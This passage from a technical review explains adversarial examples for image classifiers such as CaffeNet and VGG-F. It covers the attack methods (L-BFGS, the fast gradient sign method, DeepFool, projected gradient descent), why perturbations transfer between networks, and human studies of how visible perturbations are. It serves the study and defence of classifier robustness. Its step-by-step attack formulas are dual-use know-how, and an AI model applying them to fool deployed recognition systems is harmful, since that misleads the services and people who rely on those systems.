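# Transfer of imperceptible adversarial examples between image classifiers such as CaffeNet and VGG-F

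## Image classifiers, CaffeNet and VGG-F, and what an adversarial example is

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows, such as "viaduct" or "pug". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person would still label it as before. The alteration can be so slight that people hardly notice it. In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering this effect in 2013 and with finding that an alteration computed for one network often misleads others too. Researchers call this second effect transfer.

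Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, showed both effects with a photograph of an anemone fish. They computed the pattern of pixel changes that would most quickly make a network named VGG-16 mislabel the photograph, then added more and more of that pattern. VGG-16's label soon became wrong. So did the labels of three other networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) that had not been used to compute the pattern. All three first mislabelled the fish as "orange". When the researchers added a random pattern instead, it took a larger change to make the networks mislabel the photograph.

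CaffeNet and VGG-F, two networks from 2014, are a well-documented pair for studying transfer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed perturbations on each network and tested them on the other.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in a row, these numbers form a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A pattern of pixel changes is a direction in that space, and adding more of the pattern moves the point further in that direction.

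A convolutional network turns this vector into a label through a series of layers. The early ones are convolution layers, which apply small filters to the image. In CaffeNet's first layer, each filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and then repeats this four pixels further along. For an image of 227 by 227 pixels, this gives a grid of 55 by 55 sums, which are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. CaffeNet's first layer has 96 such filters and so produces 96 grids, to which the second layer applies its own filters. Between layers, rectification replaces negative values with zero, pooling shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and local response normalisation reduces a value when its neighbours are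 large.

The last few layers are fully connected, meaning that every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) gives the usual interpretation, that the convolution layers extract features and the fully connected layers classify them. This is a useful simplification, but training doesn't enforce such a clean split.

What comes out at the end is one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ for a network with 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

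pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

If there were only three classes, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. The formula doesn't guarantee that labels given with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time.

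Training usually measures how wrong the network is with the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. BAIR's *Brewing ImageNet*, the Berkeley guide to training CaffeNet, notes that an untrained network starts with a loss of about 7, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give (−ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9). The lowest loss on held-out images in CaffeNet's training run was 1.82, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 16% for the correct class.

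To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The computation runs backwards through the network, from the loss to the first layer. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) describes a backward pass in which every layer yields gradients for its inputs as well as its weights. Since the first layer's input is the image, the same computation can also give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list of 150,528 slopes. Training doesn't require this list, because it changes only the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the list to change the image. The pattern that Liu and colleagues added to the anemone fish was a gradient of this sort.

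### ImageNet and the two networks

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Work on adversarial examples mostly uses the subset prepared for a 2012 competition, ILSVRC 2012, which has 1,000 classes, roughly 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images that the networks do not train on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the class the network rates most probable is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five it rates most probable.

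Jia and colleagues built Caffe, an open-source software library, at the University of California, Berkeley, and released trained networks with it so that other researchers could skip the training. One of these is CaffeNet, which BVLC, the Berkeley centre that maintained the library, describes as a replication of AlexNet. AlexNet is the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton drew computer vision towards deep learning in 2012. The two differences are that CaffeNet was trained without AlexNet's random changes of lighting and that it pools before normalising rather than after.

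VGG-F comes from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, and the F stands for fast. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, trained a fast, a medium and a slow network to measure how accurate a network could be at each speed. They too started from AlexNet.

The published accuracies of the two networks are not quite comparable. BVLC's figures come from a single crop from the centre of each image. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models*, a page listing networks for a MATLAB library, gives results for both networks on the same single-crop test, and notes that some publications report lower error rates because they combine several evaluations per image. That probably explains why VGG-F's makers report a higher accuracy for it than MatConvNet does.

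| | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 227 × 227 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11, step of 4 pixels | 64 filters, 11 × 11, step of 4 pixels |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 |
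| Fully connected 6, 7, 8 | 4,096; 4,096; 1,000 outputs | 4,096; 4,096; 1,000 outputs |
| Top-5 accuracy, makers' figure | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy, same test for both | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| Top-5 accuracy, same test for both | 80.3% | 81.2% |

CaffeNet and VGG-F are nearly the same network. VGG-F has five convolutional layers, as AlexNet does, but fewer filters, although Chatfield and colleagues name "the reduced number of convolutional layers" as a main difference from AlexNet. The connections also differ slightly. In MIT CSAIL's published layer file for a version of CaffeNet trained on pictures of places, the second layer is split into two groups, so each filter there receives only half of the first layer's grids. AlexNet's designers had made such splits to spread training over two graphics cards. VGG-F has none. Chatfield's Oxford group trained it on the same images, copied AlexNet's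 training settings and wrote their code on top of Caffe.

CaffeNet and VGG-F were trained separately, so shared weights cannot explain why the same altered image fools both. But the two networks have almost everything else in common, so transfer between them is less surprising than transfer between more different networks would be.

Despite its name, VGG-16 is less similar to VGG-F than CaffeNet is. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman designed it for a study of depth, in which they built networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, according to *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015). VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, while VGG-F and CaffeNet have eight each. In MatConvNet's test, its top-1 accuracy is 71.5%, about 13 points above VGG-F's, but it processes only 200 images a second, compared with about 1,100 for either of the smaller networks.

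CaffeNet and VGG-F are now historical. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, benchmark attacks on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and on four vision transformers, a newer family of networks built around a different kind of layer. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Of the 2014 networks compared above, only VGG-16 is still used as a test case.

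### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for the original image, k(x) for the label that a network gives it, and v for the perturbation, the array of small changes added to the pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count the network as fooled on x when

k(x + v) ≠ k(x), with the size of v no larger than ξ.

The limit ξ, called the perturbation budget, is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label, which no formula captures directly. By the usual definition, an adversarial example is an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change need not be invisible, although people often assume it must be. Some perturbations are invisible, however. In the field's best-known picture, a network labels a panda "gibbon" after a perturbation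 smaller than one step on the 0–255 scale, which is too fine for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

Under the condition above, a perturbation succeeds if it changes the network's label, whether or not the original label was correct. CaffeNet mislabels about 43% of the unperturbed validation images, and a perturbation that moves one of these to another wrong label, or even to the correct one, still counts. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes. Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of perturbed images that get a wrong label, which can count mistakes the network would have made anyway as successes. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly. Percentages from different papers often measure different things, so it is worth checking how each is defined before comparing them.

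Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. For example, adding the perturbation (3, −4, 0) to a grey image of three pixels with the values (100, 150, 200) gives (103, 146, 200). This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4. The perturbation (3, 3, 3) has an ℓ2 norm of √27 ≈ 5.2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 3, so it is larger than the first by ℓ2 but smaller by ℓ∞.

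On real images, the same arithmetic applies to 150,528 values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ to 10 for ℓ∞, so that no value changes by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale, and to 2,000 for ℓ2. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average validation image (roughly 250 for ℓ∞ and 50,000 for ℓ2), but the two limits allow different changes. Changing every value by 10 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit allows a change of only about 5 per value if spread evenly, but it would also let an attacker change a few hundred values drastically and leave the rest alone. Wang and colleagues use an ℓ∞ limit of 16, so newer results often rest on a looser limit than the 2016 ones.

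The remaining terms describe what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, though Akhtar and Mian allow that the attacker may know the architecture or the training procedure. Some black-box attackers send the network many queries and adjust the image based on its outputs. Transfer requires no queries, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a source network whose weights are available and then tries it on a receiving network. Many papers call these networks the surrogate and the victim. The transfer rate is the share of images misleading the source network that also mislead the receiving one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

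Liu and colleagues tried a targeted black-box attack on Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. They did not know its network or training data, and it did not use ImageNet's list of labels. Clarifai had labelled a photograph of a viaduct "bridge", "sight", "arch", "river" and "sky". The researchers used their own networks to alter the photograph, aiming for the label "window screen", and Clarifai's new list began with "window" and "wall". The changes were larger than those in the CaffeNet and VGG-F experiments, where no single value could change by more than 10. In the two sets of targeted images sent to Clarifai, the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged about 24 and 31.

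## How a label-changing perturbation is computed

An attacker who has a network's weights can either search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, or set a maximum perturbation size and search within it for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Both searches use the gradient with respect to the pixels. The methods differ mainly in how often they compute that gradient and how they turn it into a step.

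### Minimising the perturbation with L-BFGS

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation. They scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, picked a wrong label l for an image x, and posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here r is the perturbation and f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered image. The limits on the values keep the result a valid image. The condition on the label is harder to handle, because a label jumps from one class to another and so has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore put the loss in its place, which changes smoothly, and minimised

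c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

within the same limits. The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability, and c sets the price of a larger perturbation. At a high price the best r is tiny and leaves the label alone. At a low price r grows until the label becomes l. A line search tries one value of c after another to find where the label just changes. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works, but with c multiplying the size of r, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest.)

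For each c, box-constrained L-BFGS does the minimising. This general-purpose routine uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. It would find the exact minimum if the loss had a single valley, but a network's loss has many, so the result is an approximation. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later built a stronger attack based on the same trade-off between perturbation size and loss.

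The best-known demonstration used AlexNet, the network that CaffeNet replicates. Szegedy's group took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and altered each until the label was "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as it does elsewhere in their paper, this is about 1.7 on the 0–255 scale. The changes that caused Clarifai to misclassify images were more than ten times as large.

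Szegedy and colleagues found such perturbations for every network and every image they tried. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly labelled, even though it made them hardly readable. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of image space that are too rare for random sampling to find, even though there is one near almost every image, like the rational numbers among the reals.

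Their method was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) reported in *DeepFool* that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop, for a network whose input images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

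η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε.

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. The change in loss is then the sum of each pixel value's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that value. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value's change separately, so the loss rises most when every value moves the full distance ε in the direction that raises it, however small the slope. With three slopes of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 and ε = 2, the perturbation is (2, −2, 2), and the loss rises by about 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and moves each value in the direction that lowers it.

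The method needs only one backward pass through the network, which took about 50 milliseconds per image for CaffeNet in Moosavi-Dezfooli's timings. It produced the altered panda image that GoogLeNet labeled a "gibbon". On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) mislabel 89.4% of the digits. People can easily see changes of that size but can still read the digits.

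### The linear argument in numbers

Goodfellow's group introduced the method with an explanation that contradicted the idea of pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause this vulnerability.

If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. When every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the signs are random instead, most of the products cancel, so the score changes by zero on average and typically by about ε‖w‖₂ in either direction.

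Suppose that all 150,528 weights have size 0.0001, some positive and some negative, and that ε is 1 on the 0–255 scale. The two shifts are:

- aligned signs: 150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 15.1
- random signs: √150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.039

The ratio is √150,528, or about 388. A random change would typically need about 388 steps per pixel value to match an aligned change of one step, which is more than the whole range from black to white. This is hard to picture because in three dimensions the ratio is only about 1.7.

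The ratio is highest when all the weights are of equal size. It would be about 310 if the weights followed a bell curve around zero, and 39 if only 1% were non-zero and those were equal. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along w itself, and the typical advantage over a random perturbation of the same length is about √d in d dimensions, whatever the weights are.

By the same argument, training on randomly perturbed images should give little protection, because random noise rarely points in the harmful direction. When Goodfellow's group trained maxout networks with noise of the same ε on each pixel, the networks still mislabelled 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise.

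Rectification either passes a value on unchanged or sets it to zero. A deep network built only from weighted sums and rectification is therefore exactly linear as long as no unit switches between the two. Goodfellow and his co-authors plotted a maxout network's logits for one handwritten "4" as they increased the size ε of the sign perturbation. The curves consisted of nearly straight pieces, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε rather than in isolated pockets.

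### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

With the sign method the attacker has to choose ε in advance. DeepFool works out how far to go. For a linear classifier with two classes the answer is exact. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with one label where f is positive and the other where it is negative, so that the decision boundary is where f = 0. A perturbation r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Since |w·r| is never larger than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and only a perturbation parallel to w is that short. The smallest perturbation is therefore

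r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

For an image with two pixel values, x = (10, 5), and a classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −40, the score is f(x) = 30 + 20 − 40 = 10. Since ‖w‖₂² = 25, the perturbation is r = −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). The altered image, (8.8, 3.4), has a score of zero, which puts it on the decision boundary. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 2, the smallest that reaches the boundary, and a largest change of 1.6. Lowering both values equally, as the sign method would, gives a slightly greater ℓ2 norm, 2.02, but changes each value by only 1.43, the smallest maximum change that reaches the boundary.

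For a network with many classes, DeepFool compares the current label with every other class k. It estimates the distance to the boundary with k by dividing the gap between the two scores by the norm of the difference between their gradients. The class with the nearest estimated boundary may not have the second-highest score, because a larger gap can close over a shorter distance if the gradients differ more. The algorithm moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

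Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. They divided each perturbation's ℓ2 norm by the image's norm and averaged the ratios over the test images. CIFAR-10, in the lower rows, contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not measured |
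| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not measured |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |

On CaffeNet, DeepFool's perturbations were 13 times smaller than the sign method's. Their ℓ2 norm was 0.0027 of the image's, which is 135 for an average ImageNet norm of about 50,000, or roughly a third of one step per pixel value. Like the panda's perturbation, most of such a perturbation would probably be lost when the image was saved as an ordinary file.

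The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool. DeepFool stops at the boundary for each image separately, whereas the researchers gave the sign method one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. The table also uses the ℓ2 norm, for which the sign step was not designed. The researchers compared the two methods by the ℓ∞ norm only on the smaller datasets, where DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller.

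Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) report a similar size in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. They ran DeepFool against AlexNet on 16,500 images and got an average relative size of the order of 0.001. They also divided the relative change in the network's scores by the relative change in the image, which gave an average of about 101 for DeepFool's perturbations and less than 2 for random ones of the same length. The ratio between these averages is well short of 388, probably because they counted changes in all 1,000 scores, while only the difference between two scores decides whether the label switches.

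Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the decision boundary is flat enough near an image, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial one to change the label. The proof also covers attackers who may use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. Their smallest successful perturbation should be √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. In a test on VGG-F with m at a hundredth of d, the predicted factor was 10. The average measured over 1,000 images was 1.04 times that, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

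For purely random noise, Fawzi and colleagues gave an example rather than an average. Both the random and the adversarial perturbation made VGG-F label a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke", but only the random one was plainly visible. The close fit between theory and measurement suggests that VGG-F's boundaries are nearly flat over short distances, which is why DeepFool needs so few rounds. The same research group later used DeepFool's steps to build universal perturbations.

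### Projected gradient descent, the present standard

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues turned the sign method into an iterative one by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, under the name projected gradient descent, the usual test of a network's robustness. Each step is

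xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection just means clipping. If a pixel value started at 100 and the budget is 16, anything above 116 becomes 116 and anything below 84 becomes 84. Kurakin's version starts from the original image, while Mądry's starts from a random point within the budget. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that researchers often treat the two as the same method.

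Several small steps can work much better than a single step. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. One step of 16 caused wrong labels for 49.2% of the images, and ten steps of 1.6 each, starting from the original image, caused them for 99.6%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of tests with projected gradient descent, notes that a single step underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. Researchers change the method in several ways to help perturbations transfer, such as adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

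A method that increases the loss step by step might get stuck at a low peak. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it reached were far apart, in directions nearly perpendicular to one another, but had very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher one could still exist.

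A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a mistake. Nobody can check every perturbation, so they estimate this share with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. They point out that the estimate can be too high but not too low, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

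Projected gradient descent now also outperforms DeepFool at finding small perturbations, the task DeepFool was designed for. *AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks out of 100 by how close their perturbations come to the smallest found by any tested attack. In two sets of ℓ2 trials, DeepFool's original code scored 27.1 and 1.2, while one implementation of projected gradient descent scored 87.3 and 70.6. DeepFool still needs far less computation, with about four forward passes per image compared with roughly a thousand for projected gradient descent.

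### How far linearity explains the effect

Wang's benchmark shows a limit of the linear account. If ResNet-50 were exactly linear within the budget, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and ten steps of 1.6 would produce the same image as one step of 16. The success rate instead rises from 49.2% with one step to 99.6% with ten, because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry's group also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which would not happen if the loss were linear.

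Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument about dimensions. They observed that adding pixels increases both the shift w·η and the original score w·x, so the ratio between them need not change. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once with the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the digits took perturbations with ℓ2 norms of 4.6 and 31, respectively. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier with about fifty times as many dimensions was no easier to fool.

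Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. In each image of 100 by 100 pixels, the left half was random noise and the right half was entirely black or entirely white, depending on the class. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An image could cross the decision boundary only if its right half was turned grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. It also matters whether the weight vector points along something that people can see. In Tanay and Griffin's account, adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the images.

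Goodfellow's group had the aligned shift growing in proportion to the number of dimensions d, assuming that the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that networks usually start training with weights that shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which keeps the scores at a steady size as inputs get larger. The aligned shift then grows as d × 1/√d = √d. In the worked example, weights of 1/388 would give an aligned shift of 388 and a random shift of about 1, so the ratio between the two is unchanged.

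Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that growth with √d holds at the start of training for nearly all common architectures, and found in experiments that it persists afterwards. The growth faded when they strongly penalised large gradients during training. This may reconcile their result with the one for enlarged digits, since Tanay and Griffin also trained their classifiers with a fairly strong penalty, in their case on large weights.

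The linear account is most accurate over very short distances. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, in a convolutional network with random weights, a single gradient step of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip a two-class output with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof makes the linear argument exact by showing that the network's score starts out small, its gradient is not small, and the gradient hardly changes within the distance needed to bring the score past zero. The theorem covers only untrained networks and assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the rectification in CaffeNet.

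The 1/√d estimate is still close to what DeepFool measured. For CaffeNet's input size, 1/√d is about 0.0025, and the average perturbation that fooled CaffeNet was 0.0027 of the image's norm. The theorem doesn't specify constant factors, so the close match is partly luck, but the order of magnitude is right. Linearity therefore accounts fairly well for perturbations of less than one step per pixel value, and less well for budgets of 10 or 16 steps, where attackers gain a lot by recomputing the gradient.

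Researchers still disagree about why the number of input dimensions matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested a range of architectures on image datasets of many sizes and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of dimensions rose. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the way the networks are built.

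## How visible the perturbations are to people

Researchers usually choose a perturbation budget by judgement and seldom test it on people. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the perturbations they computed for CaffeNet and VGG-F as "quasi-imperceptible". Their evidence was example pictures and the fact that they had limited the perturbations' norms to about 4% of the norm of an average image. That comparison is weak evidence because an image's norm depends mostly on its brightness. A faint pattern is easiest to see on a blank grey card, yet a card with every value at 128 has an ℓ2 norm of about 49,700, almost the same as an average photograph.

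Their ℓ∞ limit was 10, while the 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows 16. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) looked through a few hundred perturbed ImageNet photographs and estimated that perturbations made with the sign method become visible at about 15, between these two limits. They recruited no observers and called the figure a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network. Later experiments with recruited observers suggest a lower threshold, at least for people who know what to look for.

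### Detection tests

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a test in which 26 volunteers looked for perturbations in photographs of faces. The perturbations are meant to stop an image generator from learning a person's face, not to fool a classifier, but they are also made by projected gradient descent within an ℓ∞ budget. At each budget, the volunteers saw 30 pairs of an original and its perturbed version, and had to say which image was perturbed or that the two were the same. They picked the right image 35% of the time at a budget of 4, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

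The researchers treat 35% as chance, since there were three possible answers. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so anyone who saw no difference and answered "the same" was wrong. Some of the 35% may therefore be real detection. A test that includes identical pairs avoids this problem. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) reports one in which 50 people had up to ten seconds to decide whether two images were identical. The perturbations were designed to disturb responses in a visual area of the brain. People detected them with 51% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so some perturbations are imperceptible.

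In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people bird photographs one at a time and asked whether each was perturbed. People missed nearly all the faintest perturbations, spotted most of those with a budget of 4, and spotted over 80% at a budget of 8. Detection was easier than it would be in ordinary life because participants first saw examples of perturbed and clean images, then saw each photograph in five versions, four of them perturbed.

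People who are not looking for a perturbation are much more tolerant of it. *Adversarial Camouflage*, a 2020 paper on hiding attacks in natural-looking patterns, includes a study in which 130 people judged whether single images looked natural and realistic. They accepted 77.3% of the images that projected gradient descent had altered with a budget of 16. The two results at 16 are compatible because a slightly grainy photograph can look natural until the original appears beside it.

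In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much seeing the original image helps people detect perturbations. They collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students, using ten attacks of the kind described here (with a default budget of 8 where the method needs one) and ten of other kinds. Students detected 62.0% of the noise-like perturbations when they saw the original and altered images side by side, but 49.4% when they had only three clean images from the same collection for reference. The share of clean images they wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 12%, so the gap between correct detections and false alarms shrank from about 57 points to 37.

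The same researchers first tried to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but gave up because workers called about half of the pairs different, whether the images were identical or had nothing in common. *Adversarial Camouflage* recruited its participants on the same site, which is a reason for caution about its results. However, its participants accepted only 19.0% of images with a conspicuous adversarial patch, so they were not answering at random.

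The table sets the two 2025 tests beside the budgets used in transfer experiments.

| ℓ∞ budget | Faces next to their originals | Single bird photographs | Transfer experiments with this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | mostly missed | |
| 4 | 35% correct | majority detected | |
| 8 | 60.8% correct | over 80% detected | |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | CaffeNet and VGG-F, 2016 |
| 16 | 88.3% correct | not tested | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |

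Linear interpolation between the results for budgets of 8 and 16 gives about 68% correct for faces at a budget of 10. "Quasi-imperceptible" is a fair description of the CaffeNet and VGG-F perturbations if it means that a casual viewer would probably not object to the picture. It overstates how hard they are to see for someone who can compare the picture with the original, and who would usually notice the difference at a budget of 16.

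### Why a norm is a poor measure of visibility

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any value, not how many values change. Luo and colleagues found that perturbations computed with L-BFGS concentrate on the object in the picture, while the sign method changes the whole image evenly. The L-BFGS perturbations became slightly visible only when their largest change reached about 100, compared with 15 for the sign method. Both became slightly visible at an average change per value of about 15.

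The ℓ2 norm has a different limitation. It doesn't distinguish a slight change everywhere from a drastic one in a few places, and the limit of 2,000 allows either. The slight change would look like faint grain, if people noticed it at all, and the drastic one would look like specks of dust.

How visible a perturbation is depends on the image it is added to, which no norm of the perturbation takes into account. Liu, Li and colleagues found noise-like perturbations harder to spot in ImageNet's busy photographs, and very noticeable against a clean background such as blue sky or a white wall. An attacker can exploit this by choosing where to make changes, as the method in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) does with a mask based on local entropy, a measure of how varied the nearby pixels are. A small change can also look larger in a dark region.

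Visibility also depends on viewing conditions. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, and a fine pattern that is visible on a large monitor may not be visible on a small one or from further away. Researchers can control the screen and viewing distance in a laboratory but not in online studies, which supply much of the evidence.

Learned perceptual distances try to do better by comparing what a trained network extracts from two images. The best known is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes both images through a network, often AlexNet, and adds up the differences at several layers:

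d(x, x′) = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x′))‖₂²

Here aₗₚ(x) is the list of activations at layer l and position p, scaled to unit length, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. People saw an original patch with two distorted versions and chose the closer one, and training fitted the weights wₗ to their choices. The measure responds to changes in edges and textures as well as to raw pixel differences.

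Liu, Li and colleagues compared 24 measures, including LPIPS, with their students' detection rates. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a measure ranks the attacks in exactly the same order as people do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

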